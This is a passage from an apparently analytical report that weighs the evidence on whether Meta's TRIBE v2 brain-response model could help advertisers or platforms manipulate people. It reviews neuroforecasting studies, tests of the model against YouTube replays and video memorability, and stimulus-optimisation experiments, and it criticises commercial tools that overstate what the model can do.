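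| 3 | Forecasts that combine the predictions with a platform's own data beat forecasts from that data alone | The combined forecasts are no better |
| 4 | People watching the altered clip show the stronger response in a scanner | Only the model's number goes up |
| 5 | The altered clip works just as well on people who have no good reason to act | It works only on people who have a good reason |
| 6 | A company uses the method in a product, and no law or binding promise stands in the way | A law forbids it, or it costs more than it earns |

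The evidence for premise 1 is already good for average responses to films and stories, although a correlation of 0.4 still allows a lot of error. Premise 2 depends on a link between responses in a scanner and decisions, and TRIBE v2 does not represent decisions.

A platform can forecast how a new video will do by training a model on its users' past clicks. Premise 3 holds only if TRIBE v2 improves on that forecast. If it doesn't, the argument fails, but the platform might still be manipulating people with the click data.

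Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 1. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that AI models that seemed equally good at predicting monkeys' brain activity differed when researchers used them to design images to control it. As for premise 6, Meta has an obvious interest in better advertising, but The Keyword noted that the company has not positioned TRIBE v2 as an advertising tool.

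The argument works only if every premise is true, so moderate confidence in each gives low confidence in the conclusion. Someone who accepts premise 1 and gives each later premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 17% chance. But most of the premises can also be true to a small degree, in which case the model would still add a little to a company's influence.

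### Whether tuned content bypasses judgement

Changing people's brain activity doesn't necessarily bypass their judgement, because anything that changes their minds, including a good argument, also changes their brain activity. For example, TRIBE v2 predicts a stronger response in the language areas to full sentences than to lists of words. A health agency that edited a leaflet to raise that response might simply make the text easier to understand. Premise 5 sounds plausible because viewers can't observe their own brain activity, so an advertiser who raises the activity in a region they have never heard of seems to have bypassed their judgement.

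The premise is more convincing when applied to how advertisers would choose between clips. An advertiser who keeps whichever version scores highest can't tell from the score whether that version explains the product better than the others or contains a scream. If startling people raises the score more easily than explaining things to them, most winning clips will be startling. Choosing clips this way makes the advertiser careless in Klenk's sense, but doesn't guarantee that any particular clip bypasses judgement.

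Advertisers can reply that they have always tested audience reactions. Vance Packard accused the industry in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) of using psychoanalytic methods to exploit people's "hidden weaknesses and frailties". Neuromarketing firms have tracked viewers' eyes and measured the electrical response of their skin for years, as Hollow Labs pointed out in its post on TRIBE v2. Online companies run A/B tests, showing different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. If none of this makes an advertisement manipulative, it is hard to see why a predicted brain response would. An A/B test may even be more troubling, because it measures behaviour directly, often in people who don't know they are part of an experiment.

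This reply rebuts the claim that TRIBE v2 introduces a new kind of influence, but it doesn't show that the older methods were acceptable. Philosophers still dispute whether they were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued in the 1980s that advertising can be manipulative when it works by something other than information. But Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate its power.

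Replacing a test audience with a model could also remove some useful checks. People in a focus group can say that an advertisement feels dishonest, and the team may then drop it, whereas TRIBE v2 returns only numbers. Testing each version with people also costs money, which limits how many an advertiser can try. TRIBE v2 lets advertisers try more, which makes them more likely to find a clip that works for reasons nobody intended or would want to defend.

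By the hidden-influence account, where people see the content matters a great deal. People expect a company to make its advertisements as gripping as possible, but they don't expect this of a feed of friends' posts. They would probably be surprised to learn that a friend's news was missing because its predicted brain response was too low. Ranking a feed this way without telling users is therefore harder to defend than tuning an advertisement.

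Susser and colleagues worry more about personal targeting than about either. Their clearest example is a Facebook strategy document, leaked in 2017, which reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied offering such targeting. The method would rely on knowing when a particular teenager felt low, which Facebook could learn from their posts and activity. TRIBE v2 gives the same prediction for everyone, so it could at most help an advertiser decide what to show that teenager at that moment.

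Researchers could test premise 5 for a particular way of tuning content. Suppose they advertise a good savings account and a poor one, each with a plain clip and a tuned clip. With the plain clips, 10% of viewers choose the good account and 4% choose the poor one. If the tuned clips raise these figures to 15% and 9%, tuning has added the same five percentage points regardless of the account's quality, as premise 5 predicts. If only the good account's figure rises to 15%, the tuning has probably helped people notice a good offer. The researchers would not need a brain scanner, and they could use imaginary accounts so that nobody lost money, although people may choose more carefully with their own money.

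## Whether predicted brain responses forecast what people do

Tuning a clip with TRIBE v2 can influence people only if the predicted brain responses are related to what people do. Meta's paper on the model reports no test against behaviour. For more than a decade, researchers have compared real brain scans with sales, donations and viewing figures. In July 2026, outsiders published two comparisons of the model's predictions with what people replay and remember.

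### Forecasts from real scans

Neuroforecasting means using the brain responses of a small group to forecast what a large population will do. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* describes a pioneering 2012 study in which Berns and Moore found a significant correlation between listeners' brain activity and the popularity of songs over the next three years. The activity was in the ventral striatum, a deep structure that contains the nucleus accumbens, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Neuroscientists associate both regions with reward and value.

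Later studies also compared the scans with the volunteers' own choices and opinions, which are much cheaper to collect. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to give money to each of 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. One decision was picked at random, and the volunteers paid real money if they had said yes. Weeks later, half of the films had reached their funding targets. Those films had produced more activity in the volunteers' nucleus accumbens, but the volunteers' choices and ratings did not predict which films would succeed. A repeat with 32 people and another 36 films found the same pattern.

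In *A neural model of valuation and information virality* (2017), Scholz, Baek and colleagues showed two groups of volunteers the headlines and summaries of 80 New York Times health articles. Readers had shared the articles a total of 117,611 times within 30 days of publication, and had more often shared those that produced more activity in the volunteers' ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

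*Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market* (Tong, Acikalin and colleagues, 2020) did something similar with 32 YouTube videos. Videos did better online if activity in the first four seconds was higher in the accumbens and lower in the anterior insula, which neuroscientists associate with anxiety and general arousal. Average activity over the whole video did not significantly improve the forecasts.

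In the best recent follow-up, *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (2025), Genevsky, Tong and Knutson reused scans from the Kickstarter repeat and the YouTube study to forecast the choices of 2,956 and 992 new people online. The scanned volunteers' own choices became less predictive as the online participants differed more from them in age, education and other respects, but their accumbens activity remained predictive. The researchers suggest that people share a quick emotional reaction, while their later deliberation varies more from person to person.

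| Study | People scanned | Outcome | Forecast from brain activity | Forecast from volunteers' choices or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017 | 30 | Funding of 36 films | 59% right | 53% right |
| Same, repeat | 32 | Funding of 36 films | 61% right | 56% right |
| Scholz and colleagues, first group | 41 | Shares of 80 articles | 17.5% of variance | 11.3% of variance |
| Same, second group | 39 | Shares of 76 articles | 9.6% of variance | 13.8% of variance |
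| Tong and colleagues | 40 | Daily views of 32 videos | 28% of variance | Not significant |
| Same | 40 | Share of each video watched | 16% of variance | 35% of variance |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2025 | 32 | Online choices among 36 films | 25% of variance | 10%, not significant |
| Same | 33 | Online choices about 32 videos | 22% of variance | 0.5%, not significant |

The brain data did better in six of the eight comparisons. They can also improve a forecast when they are the weaker predictor. Combining brain activity with the volunteers' behaviour and ratings explained 51% of the variance in the share of each video that people watched.

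These are good reasons to think that some brain activity tracks what large numbers of people do, but the effects may be smaller than they look. No study in the table used more than 80 items. Three of the four papers share authors, and the 2025 follow-up contains no new scans. The online choices it forecast correlated only weakly (0.12 and 0.24) with what had happened on Kickstarter and YouTube. *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements*, a 2022 study, describes neuroforecasting studies as limited in number and scope.

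The type of picture in an appeal can also predict its success as well as a brain scan does. The appeals in the first Kickstarter study were divided evenly among pictures of faces, places and text, and 83%, 17% and 50% of them, respectively, were funded. Predicting success for every face and failure for every place, and guessing at random for text, would have been right about 72% of the time. That is better than the 59% in the table and the 67% the researchers got using activity across the whole brain. The rule is obvious only in hindsight, and accumbens activity still helped predict funding after the researchers accounted for picture type. But researchers testing a brain-based forecast should compare it with forecasts from simple clues like this one.

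*ViASNet* (2026), which presents a model of where viewers of video advertisements look, cites a 2015 advertising comparison of eye tracking, EEG and fMRI in which fMRI was the best predictor.

### Whether TRIBE v2 predicts the useful regions

The accumbens has the best record in these studies, but the standard release of TRIBE v2 leaves it out, along with other deep structures. The standard model does cover the anterior insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which are part of the cortex. But activity in the medial prefrontal cortex did not forecast the crowd's behaviour in either the Kickstarter or the YouTube studies, even where it predicted the volunteers' own choices.

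Some evidence is more encouraging for a model of the cortex. *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity* (Doré, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) measured how closely volunteers' brain responses to each article matched a whole-brain pattern that earlier studies had tied to reward. The public shared articles with a closer match more, even after accounting for activity in the usual reward regions and the volunteers' own reports.

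Other studies compare brain responses between people. *Perceived community alignment increases information sharing* reports that people were more likely to share material that produced similar responses across brains, including in sensory regions, which TRIBE v2 predicts comparatively well. But measuring similarity requires separate responses from several people, and the released model produces only one response.

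Even if TRIBE v2 predicted activity in a useful brain region well, it might not forecast behavior well. Tong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between early accumbens activity and daily views. If TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with that activity, as high as its best score for the cortex, their correlation with views could be anything from −0.63 to almost 1. The range is this wide because the model might capture the part of the activity that is related to views or the part that isn't.

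If the predictions were related to views only through the accumbens, their correlation with views would be 0.46 × 0.4, or about 0.18. The model's scores were two to three times lower for deep structures, which would reduce the correlation to between 0.06 and 0.09, or less than 1% of the variance. TRIBE v2 could do better if its predictions also reflected other things that make videos popular, but researchers would have to show that directly.

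### Why a strong response doesn't mean interest, desire or agreement

Reverse inference means concluding that a person had a certain mental state because a certain brain region was active. It is often unreliable because most regions take part in many kinds of mental activity.

Suppose one in five clips makes viewers want a product, and a brain region becomes active during 80% of those clips and 40% of the others. Out of 100 clips, the region will be active during 16 of the 20 that produce desire and 32 of the 80 that don't. Only a third of the clips that activate the region (16 of 48) therefore produce desire. The activity raises the probability of desire from 20% to 33%, but a marketer who infers desire from it will usually be wrong.

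Activity in a brain region can reveal little about what a viewer is thinking, even if the region is associated with a particular kind of thought. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) tested how well simple visual features, such as edges and colours, predicted the brain activity of 66 people watching films. The features came from the first layer of an image-recognition network. They worked best in visual and attention networks, but did comparably well in the default-mode network, which neuroscientists often associate with daydreaming and thinking about oneself. A peak in the default-mode network could therefore mean either that the film has made viewers reflect on their lives or that its lighting has changed.

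A response in a sensory region is weak evidence of interest. In the Kickstarter studies, pictures of faces and places raised activity in the regions that specialise in them, but that activity did not forecast funding. Those regions are also among the ones where TRIBE v2's simulated experiments worked best.

Activity in the accumbens forecast which films would raise their money, but the same volunteers' ratings of how much they liked the films did not, so even accumbens activity is not a simple measure of liking. Results for the amygdala, which popular accounts often call the brain's fear centre, were less consistent. In the first Kickstarter study, people with more amygdala activity were less likely to fund a film, but the repeat study found no significant relationship.

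People can also respond strongly to a message without agreeing with it. In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, smokers viewed anti-smoking web banners in a brain scanner, and researchers compared their responses with how often people had clicked on the same banners in a real campaign. Banners got fewer clicks when the brain responses looked more like the known patterns for negative emotion and vividness. A campaign that used brain responses to pick the most upsetting banners would probably have done worse.

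Neuroforecasting can avoid reverse inference. If activity in some brain region reliably forecasts sales, an advertiser doesn't need to know what the activity means. But the relationship has to hold for the kind of content and the outcome the advertiser cares about, and a result for documentary films may not apply to banner ads. TRIBE v2 adds another source of error because the brain activity is itself predicted, not measured.

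### The test against YouTube replays

For many popular videos, YouTube publishes a graph showing which parts viewers replay most. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether the model's predictions could forecast the peaks in these graphs. They used the first minute of 48 videos, 17 of them music and the rest from ten other categories, including comedy, science and food. They call the model TRIBE, but they ran the released TRIBE v2.

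For each second t, they reduced the predicted responses P at all 20,484 vertices to one number:

e(t) = √[Σ P(t)² / 20,484]

Squaring removes the sign, so a large predicted fall in activity raises e(t) as much as a large predicted rise. e(t) therefore measures how far predicted activity across the whole cortex is from its usual level, which is roughly what people mean by a strong brain response.

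Viewers tend to replay the openings of videos regardless of content, and the predicted response often declines over a clip. Two series that both decline over time will correlate even if the model's predictions contain no information about which moments are good. Sahu and Pandey therefore fitted a quadratic curve over time to each series, subtracted it, and correlated what was left.

The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15, so it was indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.040 for loudness alone and −0.061 for movement on screen. TRIBE v2 was not a significantly better predictor than loudness.

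Restricting the analysis to particular parts of the cortex didn't help. Correlations for the visual, auditory, salience, frontal and parietal networks ranged from −0.010 to 0.088, and the highest would not have been significant after correcting for the number of tests. Sahu and Pandey also tried the signed average response in three regions from the neuroforecasting literature. The correlations were 0.088 for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 0.015 for the anterior cingulate and 0.037 for the anterior insula, none of them significant.

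The model's predictions didn't identify which videos were more popular overall, either. Its average predicted response had a correlation of −0.09 with view counts and −0.14 with likes, again not significant. This is a weaker test, because only videos with large audiences have replay graphs, so the sample left out unpopular videos.

Sahu and Pandey trained a statistical model to forecast replays from the full pattern of predicted brain responses, but it did no better than guessing the average replay curve of the other videos. Both methods gave a correlation of 0.47 on videos the model had not seen. After they more thoroughly removed the trend shared across videos, the model's correlation fell to 0.14, and its forecasts matched other videos just as well (0.15). Without these comparisons, anyone who trains a model on replay graphs could advertise accuracy that has nothing to do with the brain.

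Sahu and Pandey ran the same check on the descriptions that TRIBE v2 receives as input. V-JEPA 2's description of the pictures had a correlation of 0.12 with the right video and 0.05 with the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Another version of V-JEPA 2 produced a larger, significant difference (0.13 against 0.00). The descriptions of sound and words showed no effect. Sahu and Pandey call the visual result suggestive at best. If it is real, converting the pictures into predicted brain responses lost useful information. They suggest that a model trained to predict the typical response removes whatever is unusual about a video.

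There was one more approach to try. *Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception* had linked viewers' engagement from moment to moment with how closely the EEG recordings of 20 people resembled one another. TRIBE v2 could not repeat this, because Sahu and Pandey found no parameters for individual people in the released file. (This also answers the earlier question about the training volunteers: their personal layers are not in it.)

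They therefore used the public scans of four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers to build simpler models of them. The models' predictions for new episodes of *Friends* correlated with the volunteers' actual responses at about 0.15. The similarity between the four predicted responses correlated with replays at −0.04.

The study's results make a true correlation above about 0.14 unlikely, but one of 0.1 remains possible. Sahu and Pandey calculate that the data are about three times more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. The replay graphs were consistent enough for a perfect forecast to score about 0.9, so unreliable graphs do not explain the low correlation.

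A correlation of 0.14 would account for about 2% of the variation in replays within a video. Predictions this weak are far from mind control, but a company with billions of views might still want them if its own data didn't already contain the same information.

Sahu and Pandey stress that their test could not include the accumbens. They also consider replays a biased measure, because people jump back for many reasons. They would prefer the retention figures that YouTube gives to creators, which show when viewers leave. Replays are also a poor measure of persuasion, since someone may rewind a cooking video only to check how much salt to add.

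### The test against memory

TRIBE v2 did better in a test of memorability, the probability that people will recognise a short clip when they see it again. In *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, Rodrigues (2026) chose this outcome because some clips are reliably more memorable than others, and because earlier studies had traced the effect partly to visual areas on the underside of the brain, which the standard model covers.

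If the model's predictions forecast memorability, that might be due entirely to V-JEPA 2's description of the pictures and not to the brain data. To test this, Rodrigues trained one forecasting model on the predicted brain responses, averaged over each clip, and another of the same kind on V-JEPA 2's description. Rodrigues used 499 three-second clips from Memento10k and 820 longer ones from VideoMem, two public collections with measured memorability scores. The results are rank correlations, which compare the order of the forecasts with the order of the measured scores.

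| Training clips | Test clips | Predicted brain responses | V-JEPA 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | Memento10k | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | VideoMem | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| Memento10k | VideoMem | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| VideoMem | Memento10k | 0.139 | 0.450 |

The predicted brain responses did better on test clips from VideoMem and worse on those from Memento10k. Rodrigues split each collection into training and test sets in ten different ways, and the ranking within each collection never changed. A direct test of the reversal gave a p-value of 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

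Rodrigues had not expected a reversal. The plan, fixed before scoring, was to test whether predicted brain responses would score at least 0.02 higher on Memento10k, but they scored 0.05 lower. The paper openly reports this failure, and Rodrigues found the reversal only afterward. Longer clips and different subject matter are the obvious possible causes, but two collections are not enough to establish the cause.

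The advantage on VideoMem would be the best evidence so far that the brain data add something. But it could also arise because TRIBE v2 merely compresses V-JEPA 2's description into a more convenient form. Rodrigues tried compressing and adjusting the description directly, and after training on Memento10k this scored at most 0.325 on VideoMem, compared with 0.377 for the predicted responses.

Some of the advantage could instead come from a better description of the pictures, because Rodrigues may have used a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 as the control than the one inside TRIBE v2. The control's description had 1,024 numbers per clip, while d'Ascoli and colleagues report 1,280 for the version in TRIBE v2.

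On Memento10k, the predicted responses did worse than V-JEPA 2's description, but adding them to it raised the correlation from 0.594 to 0.609, so they were not completely redundant. Including changes in the predicted response during a clip was no better than using its average alone. Rodrigues attributes this to the slowness of fMRI, since a three-second clip yields only three or four predicted readings, while the brain's response to a memorable image ends within about 0.6 seconds.

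These results do not mean that a stronger predicted response makes a clip more memorable. Rodrigues's forecasting model learned which response patterns were associated with memorability from hundreds of clips with known scores. A marketer who downloads TRIBE v2 does not get such scores. Recent systems that use image and language models without predicted brain responses reach correlations of about 0.67 to 0.74, but these figures are not directly comparable with Rodrigues's because he used only part of each collection. The audit does not establish whether a more flexible forecasting method, a model of individual viewers or a different outcome would change the result.

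### Buying, believing and sharing

Nobody appears to have published a test of TRIBE v2's predictions against purchases, ad clicks, sharing, changes of opinion or viewers' reported emotions. Research using real brain scans gives some reason to run one. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness*, a 2024 study of Islamic State propaganda videos, found that similarity between viewers' responses in brain circuits for reward and for thinking about other people's minds predicted how persuasive the videos were. Measuring that similarity again requires separate responses from several viewers.

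There is some evidence that predicted brain responses track memory, none that they track replays, and no direct evidence either way for the outcomes that worry people most. The idea that the predictions add something to a platform's own data has even less support, because no published test has included such data. The two comparisons with simpler signals are discouraging for replays and mixed for memory.

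Predicted brain responses would be most useful to a platform before anyone has watched a video, because once a few thousand people have seen it, their clicks and viewing times measure its appeal directly. A fair test would therefore run TRIBE v2 on thousands of new uploads before release, including those that go on to fail. The platform would forecast viewing time from what it already knows, such as the uploader's record and an ordinary description of the video, then check whether adding the predicted brain responses improved the forecast. Only a large platform could run this test, and it would have little reason to publish a positive result.

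Outsiders could settle the question about replays with far fewer resources. Results varied so much between Sahu and Pandey's videos that narrowing the uncertainty from ±0.09 to ±0.03 would take about 465 videos. At their speed of 6 to 13 minutes per video, that would take about 50 to 100 hours on one graphics processor.

Researchers could also fairly easily fill the gap in the evidence about the accumbens. Tong and colleagues have published the data from their YouTube study, so researchers could train the version of TRIBE v2 that covers deep structures, run it on the same 32 videos, and compare its predictions with the scans and the view counts. If the predictions didn't match the scans, a better model of the accumbens might still forecast views. If they matched the scans but not the view counts, the model would be missing the part of the response that matters for popularity, and greater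 accuracy alone might not help. Thirty-two videos are too few for a firm answer, but the comparison would show which problem to work on.

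## Choosing and editing content by its predicted brain response

Anyone who wants to influence people with TRIBE v2 has to use its predictions to change content in a way that makes real brains respond more strongly, which was premise 4 of the manipulation argument. Researchers have done this with pictures and sentences, using other encoding models. Developers began applying TRIBE v2 to headlines and short videos within days of its release, but a higher score from the model doesn't guarantee a stronger response in a real brain.

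### Two ways to raise a predicted response

The simplest method is to produce many versions of something, score each with the model and keep the best. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) made this search more efficient by creating new versions from the highest-scoring ones. Its system describes a two-second video as a list of attributes, such as subject, lighting and camera movement, and a video generator turns the list into a clip. An encoding model scores 20 candidates by the response it predicts in a chosen brain region. The software keeps the top 30%, mixes their attributes, changes some at random and produces the next batch. It uses 400 evaluations to find the best still picture and another 200 to find the best way to make it move.

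The encoding model in NEvo isn't TRIBE v2, but both use V-JEPA 2 and were trained on some of the same brain scans. NEvo's model predicted that the finished videos would evoke responses at least as strong as those to films neuroscientists had designed for the same regions. Tang and colleagues did not show the videos to anyone in a scanner, and they scored them with the same model that had guided the search.

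The other method alters a single stimulus step by step. An encoding model is a long chain of arithmetic, so software can calculate whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the predicted response. It nudges every pixel in the helpful direction, recalculates and repeats. Bladon and Bent took 3,000 such steps for each of the TRIBE v2 images described earlier, using one consumer graphics card. Apart from a small penalty on fine texture, they maximised

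score = (average prediction in the target region) − (average prediction in the rest of the cortex)

They subtracted the second term because images made without it tended to raise the predictions for many regions at once.

Step-by-step editing normally requires the model's weights, which Meta has published. Picking the best version requires only the scores, so it would also work through a website that kept the weights private. Picking the best version also currently seems to work better for video. When Tang and colleagues tried an established step-by-step technique on video, it produced no meaningful clips, and the predicted responses were lower than for an average real video.

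### Tests on real brains

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, tested selected photographs and computer-generated pictures on six people. They ran 72,000 photographs through encoding models built from eight other people's scans. For each of three brain regions, which specialise in faces, bodies and written words respectively, they kept the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response. They also had an image generator make 40 pictures designed to raise the predicted response.

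The selected photographs and the generated pictures both produced stronger responses in the target regions than pictures with average predictions did. But the generated pictures did no better than the photographs in the face and body regions, and did worse in the word region, perhaps because the generator couldn't draw readable text. The gains were larger where the encoding model was more accurate, so a better model should give more control.

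Gu and colleagues then used each volunteer's scans to tailor pictures to that person's face area, but this added fairly little. The tailored pictures did not produce a significantly stronger response there than pictures made for the group. Some other face regions did respond more to tailored pictures, but only when the pictures were generated.

Step-by-step editing has also worked on people whose predicted responses were not used to make the images. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) made images for five visual regions using the average predicted responses of four people, then scanned four other people as they viewed the images. In three of the regions, images made for that region produced significantly stronger responses than images made for the other regions.

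The amygdala is more relevant to fears about emotional manipulation. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) took 65 photographs predicted to have almost no effect on it and altered them to raise the predicted response. Most of the altered images showed faces with strong expressions, such as open-mouthed smiles. The amygdalas of six new volunteers responded more to these images than to the originals, but no more than to the best ordinary photographs. An advertiser could therefore have got as strong a response from an ordinary photograph, such as one of someone laughing. Images designed to reduce the response had no significant effect compared with the originals.

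The largest effects come from language. For *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They trained an encoding model to predict the average response of the brain's language areas from the numerical descriptions that GPT2-XL, an older language model, gives of the sentences. For sentences it hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, against an estimated maximum of 0.56.

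The team then searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. In three new people, the first group raised the response by 85.7% over ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it by 97.5%. When four more people read the sentences in blocks of one kind, the effects were smaller, with a 12.9% increase and a 56.6% decrease. Tuckute and colleagues also tried editing random sentences step by step. Sentences edited to raise the response did so by 57% in two people, but those edited to lower it failed, most likely because the edits often produced something close to a list of words.

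Surprising and slightly malformed sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will" and "Buy sell signals remains a particular", produced the strongest responses in the language areas, perhaps because readers had to work harder to make sense of them. "We were sitting on the couch" was one of the sentences that reduced activity there. A copywriter who maximised activity in the language areas could therefore easily end up with worse advertisements.

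These four experiments support premise 4 for pictures and sentences, but they used few volunteers and encoding models other than TRIBE v2. None tested whether anyone changed a belief or bought anything. Nobody appears to have published a test in which people in a scanner watched clips edited to raise TRIBE v2's predictions. The monkey experiments described earlier showed that success with one model doesn't guarantee success with another.

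### What the best of ten versions is worth

Suppose a bank makes ten versions of an advertisement and keeps the one with the highest predicted brain response. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the score and the outcome the bank cares about, such as clicks. If both follow normal distributions, a version that scores s standard deviations above average should have an outcome ρ × s standard deviations above average. The expected gain from keeping the best of n versions is therefore

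expected gain = ρ × E[max of n]

where E[max of n] is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions | Average top score | Gain if ρ = 0.1 | Gain if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 1.62 |

All these figures are in standard deviations. Suppose 1% of viewers click on a typical version, and the standard deviation of click rates between versions is 0.1 percentage points. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.1, the bank can expect a click rate of about 1.015%, which over 100 million views means about 15,000 extra clicks on top of a million. With a ρ of 0.5, it can expect about 77,000 extra clicks.

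A weak score can therefore be useful at a large scale, even though it is barely better than a coin toss in any single comparison. When two versions are compared, the higher-scoring one is actually better about 53% of the time if ρ is 0.1, and 67% of the time if ρ is 0.5. Improving the score also helps more than producing more versions, since raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the gain by five, while going from ten versions to a thousand only about doubles it.

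ρ should be measured among the versions being compared. A score might distinguish a car advertisement from a perfume advertisement but be useless for choosing among ten edits of the same car advertisement. Nobody has published this correlation for TRIBE v2 and clicks, and Sahu and Pandey's results for replays suggest it could be zero.

### How a score can rise without the outcome

Choosing the version with the highest score favours versions that really are better, but also versions the model overestimates. In the bank's example, with a thousand versions and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between score and outcome, the top version's score can be expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its outcome only 0.32 above.

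A more intensive search can give worse results, because it may reach material unlike anything researchers have tested the model on. Bladon and Bent's best grey image for the face area had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a real face, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. The search more likely found a pattern that TRIBE v2 and V-JEPA 2 handle badly, since a blurry arrangement of eyes and jaw lines is unlikely to excite the face area four times as much as a real face does.

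When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the score rose slightly, to 0.343, and the software added a fine pink and teal texture that had little to do with faces. They call such images adversarial super-stimuli. They compared the images with only one photograph and one drawing and have not shown them to people in a scanner, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown. An editor who picks the best of ten ordinary clips runs much less risk of such exaggeration, because all ten look like normal video.

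To limit the problem, Chen and colleagues checked each image with a separate encoding model and stopped altering it once the change in that model's prediction reached 95% of its maximum. Still, their images did no better than good photographs in real amygdalas. Such a check also can't help if the brain response is the wrong target. Adding more faces to a commercial might well increase activity in viewers' face areas without increasing sales.

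### Tools built on TRIBE v2

Yesilyurt's search-engine tool, NeuralSEO, came out four days after TRIBE v2. A user enters a keyword, and Google's Gemini writes 10 to 20 possible page titles. A synthetic voice reads each title aloud, because TRIBE v2 takes its text from timed speech. The tool ranks the titles by the predicted response in frontal attention networks and the salience network, which responds to things that stand out. Yesilyurt presents the result as a ranking by predicted click rate "without A/B testing".

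He reports no comparison between the rankings and actual clicks. He calls the tool experimental and its scores "directional signals", which is more cautious than his claim that it predicts the human response directly. The model also does not match the task, because people glance at a search result and decide whether it answers their question, while TRIBE v2 predicts the slow blood-oxygen response of someone listening to the title with no question in mind.

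In *Meta Built a Brain Simulator* (2026), a short video dated 10 April, a creator named Ethan described a loop for editing his clips. He gets a predicted activation score for each second and assumes that viewers scroll away when it is low. He rewrites the low-scoring parts, renders the clip again and repeats until every part scores above a threshold. This is a step-by-step search done by hand, with the same risk of raising the score without improving the clip for viewers. He gives no figures on whether people watched the edited clips for longer.

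A tool on the model-hosting site Replicate gives clips of up to a minute a "virality score". It averages predicted activity in groups of cortical regions, labels each group and combines the averages with fixed weights: 30% reward, 25% emotion, 20% attention, 15% social relevance and 10% novelty. Its description calls the score a heuristic, not a scientific measurement. The description also notes that the same file always gets the same score, but this consistency doesn't show that the score is accurate. *Ad Brain Scorer* similarly turns the predictions into seven scores for advertisements and lets users compare several advertisements side by side.

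These labels depend on reverse inference. The reward score also draws partly on the medial prefrontal cortex, where activity did not forecast the public's behaviour in the Kickstarter and YouTube studies.

Some vendors advertise results that the standard model can't provide. NeuralPrint offers "persuasion" as a scoring objective and tells marketers they can predict purchase intent "at the brain level". Its sample report gives the amygdala a score of 71%. NeuroPeer's *Neural Simulation Engine* describes a "hook score" that compares the nucleus accumbens with the anterior insula during the first three seconds, and cites the YouTube study by Tong and colleagues. Both companies advertise the standard model's 20,484 points on the cortex, which include neither the amygdala nor the accumbens.

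MindReader's *Mind Reading 101* describes its product's limits more openly. It tells customers that the tool predicts an average response instead of measuring one, that predictions are noisier for unusual material such as abstract animation, and that the tool does not declare a winner between two versions. Yet it also promises a stable estimate of what people in general "would do", although TRIBE v2 does not predict behaviour. It supports this promise with research in which brain activity during anti-smoking advertisements had a correlation of 0.87 with calls to a quitting helpline. That research and the study NeuroPeer cites both measured volunteers' brain activity in a scanner, so neither shows that predicted activity would work as well.

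Some of these tools may violate the model's non-commercial licence. Nasirzadeh Orang and While, who tested the model on charts, suggest that designers use it only as a supplement, to compare how design choices affect perception.

### What platforms can already measure

A large platform can measure how people respond to an advertisement by running an A/B test and counting the clicks. The bank's example gives a rough idea of how accurate a brain score would have to be to add much to such a test. If the click rate is about 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between versions, the rate measured on 100 people per version has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the true rate. With 10,000 people per version, the correlation rises to about 0.7. In this example, a brain score with a ρ of 0.1 predicts the click rate about as well as a test with 100 views per version, which Facebook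 or Instagram could collect almost at once.

Live tests also measure sales, or clicks, which are an imperfect sign of a sale but more closely related to one than blood flow in the cortex is.

Meta already trains its systems on this kind of data. Oninvest's *Meta responded to reports about the possible use of Google's AI model* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's claim that new recommendation models had increased conversions (purchases or other actions advertisers want) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook in one quarter. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, reported in October that the company was again crediting AI with more clicks and conversions. These figures and claims come from Meta, which has an interest in impressing advertisers, but it can at least count clicks and conversions.

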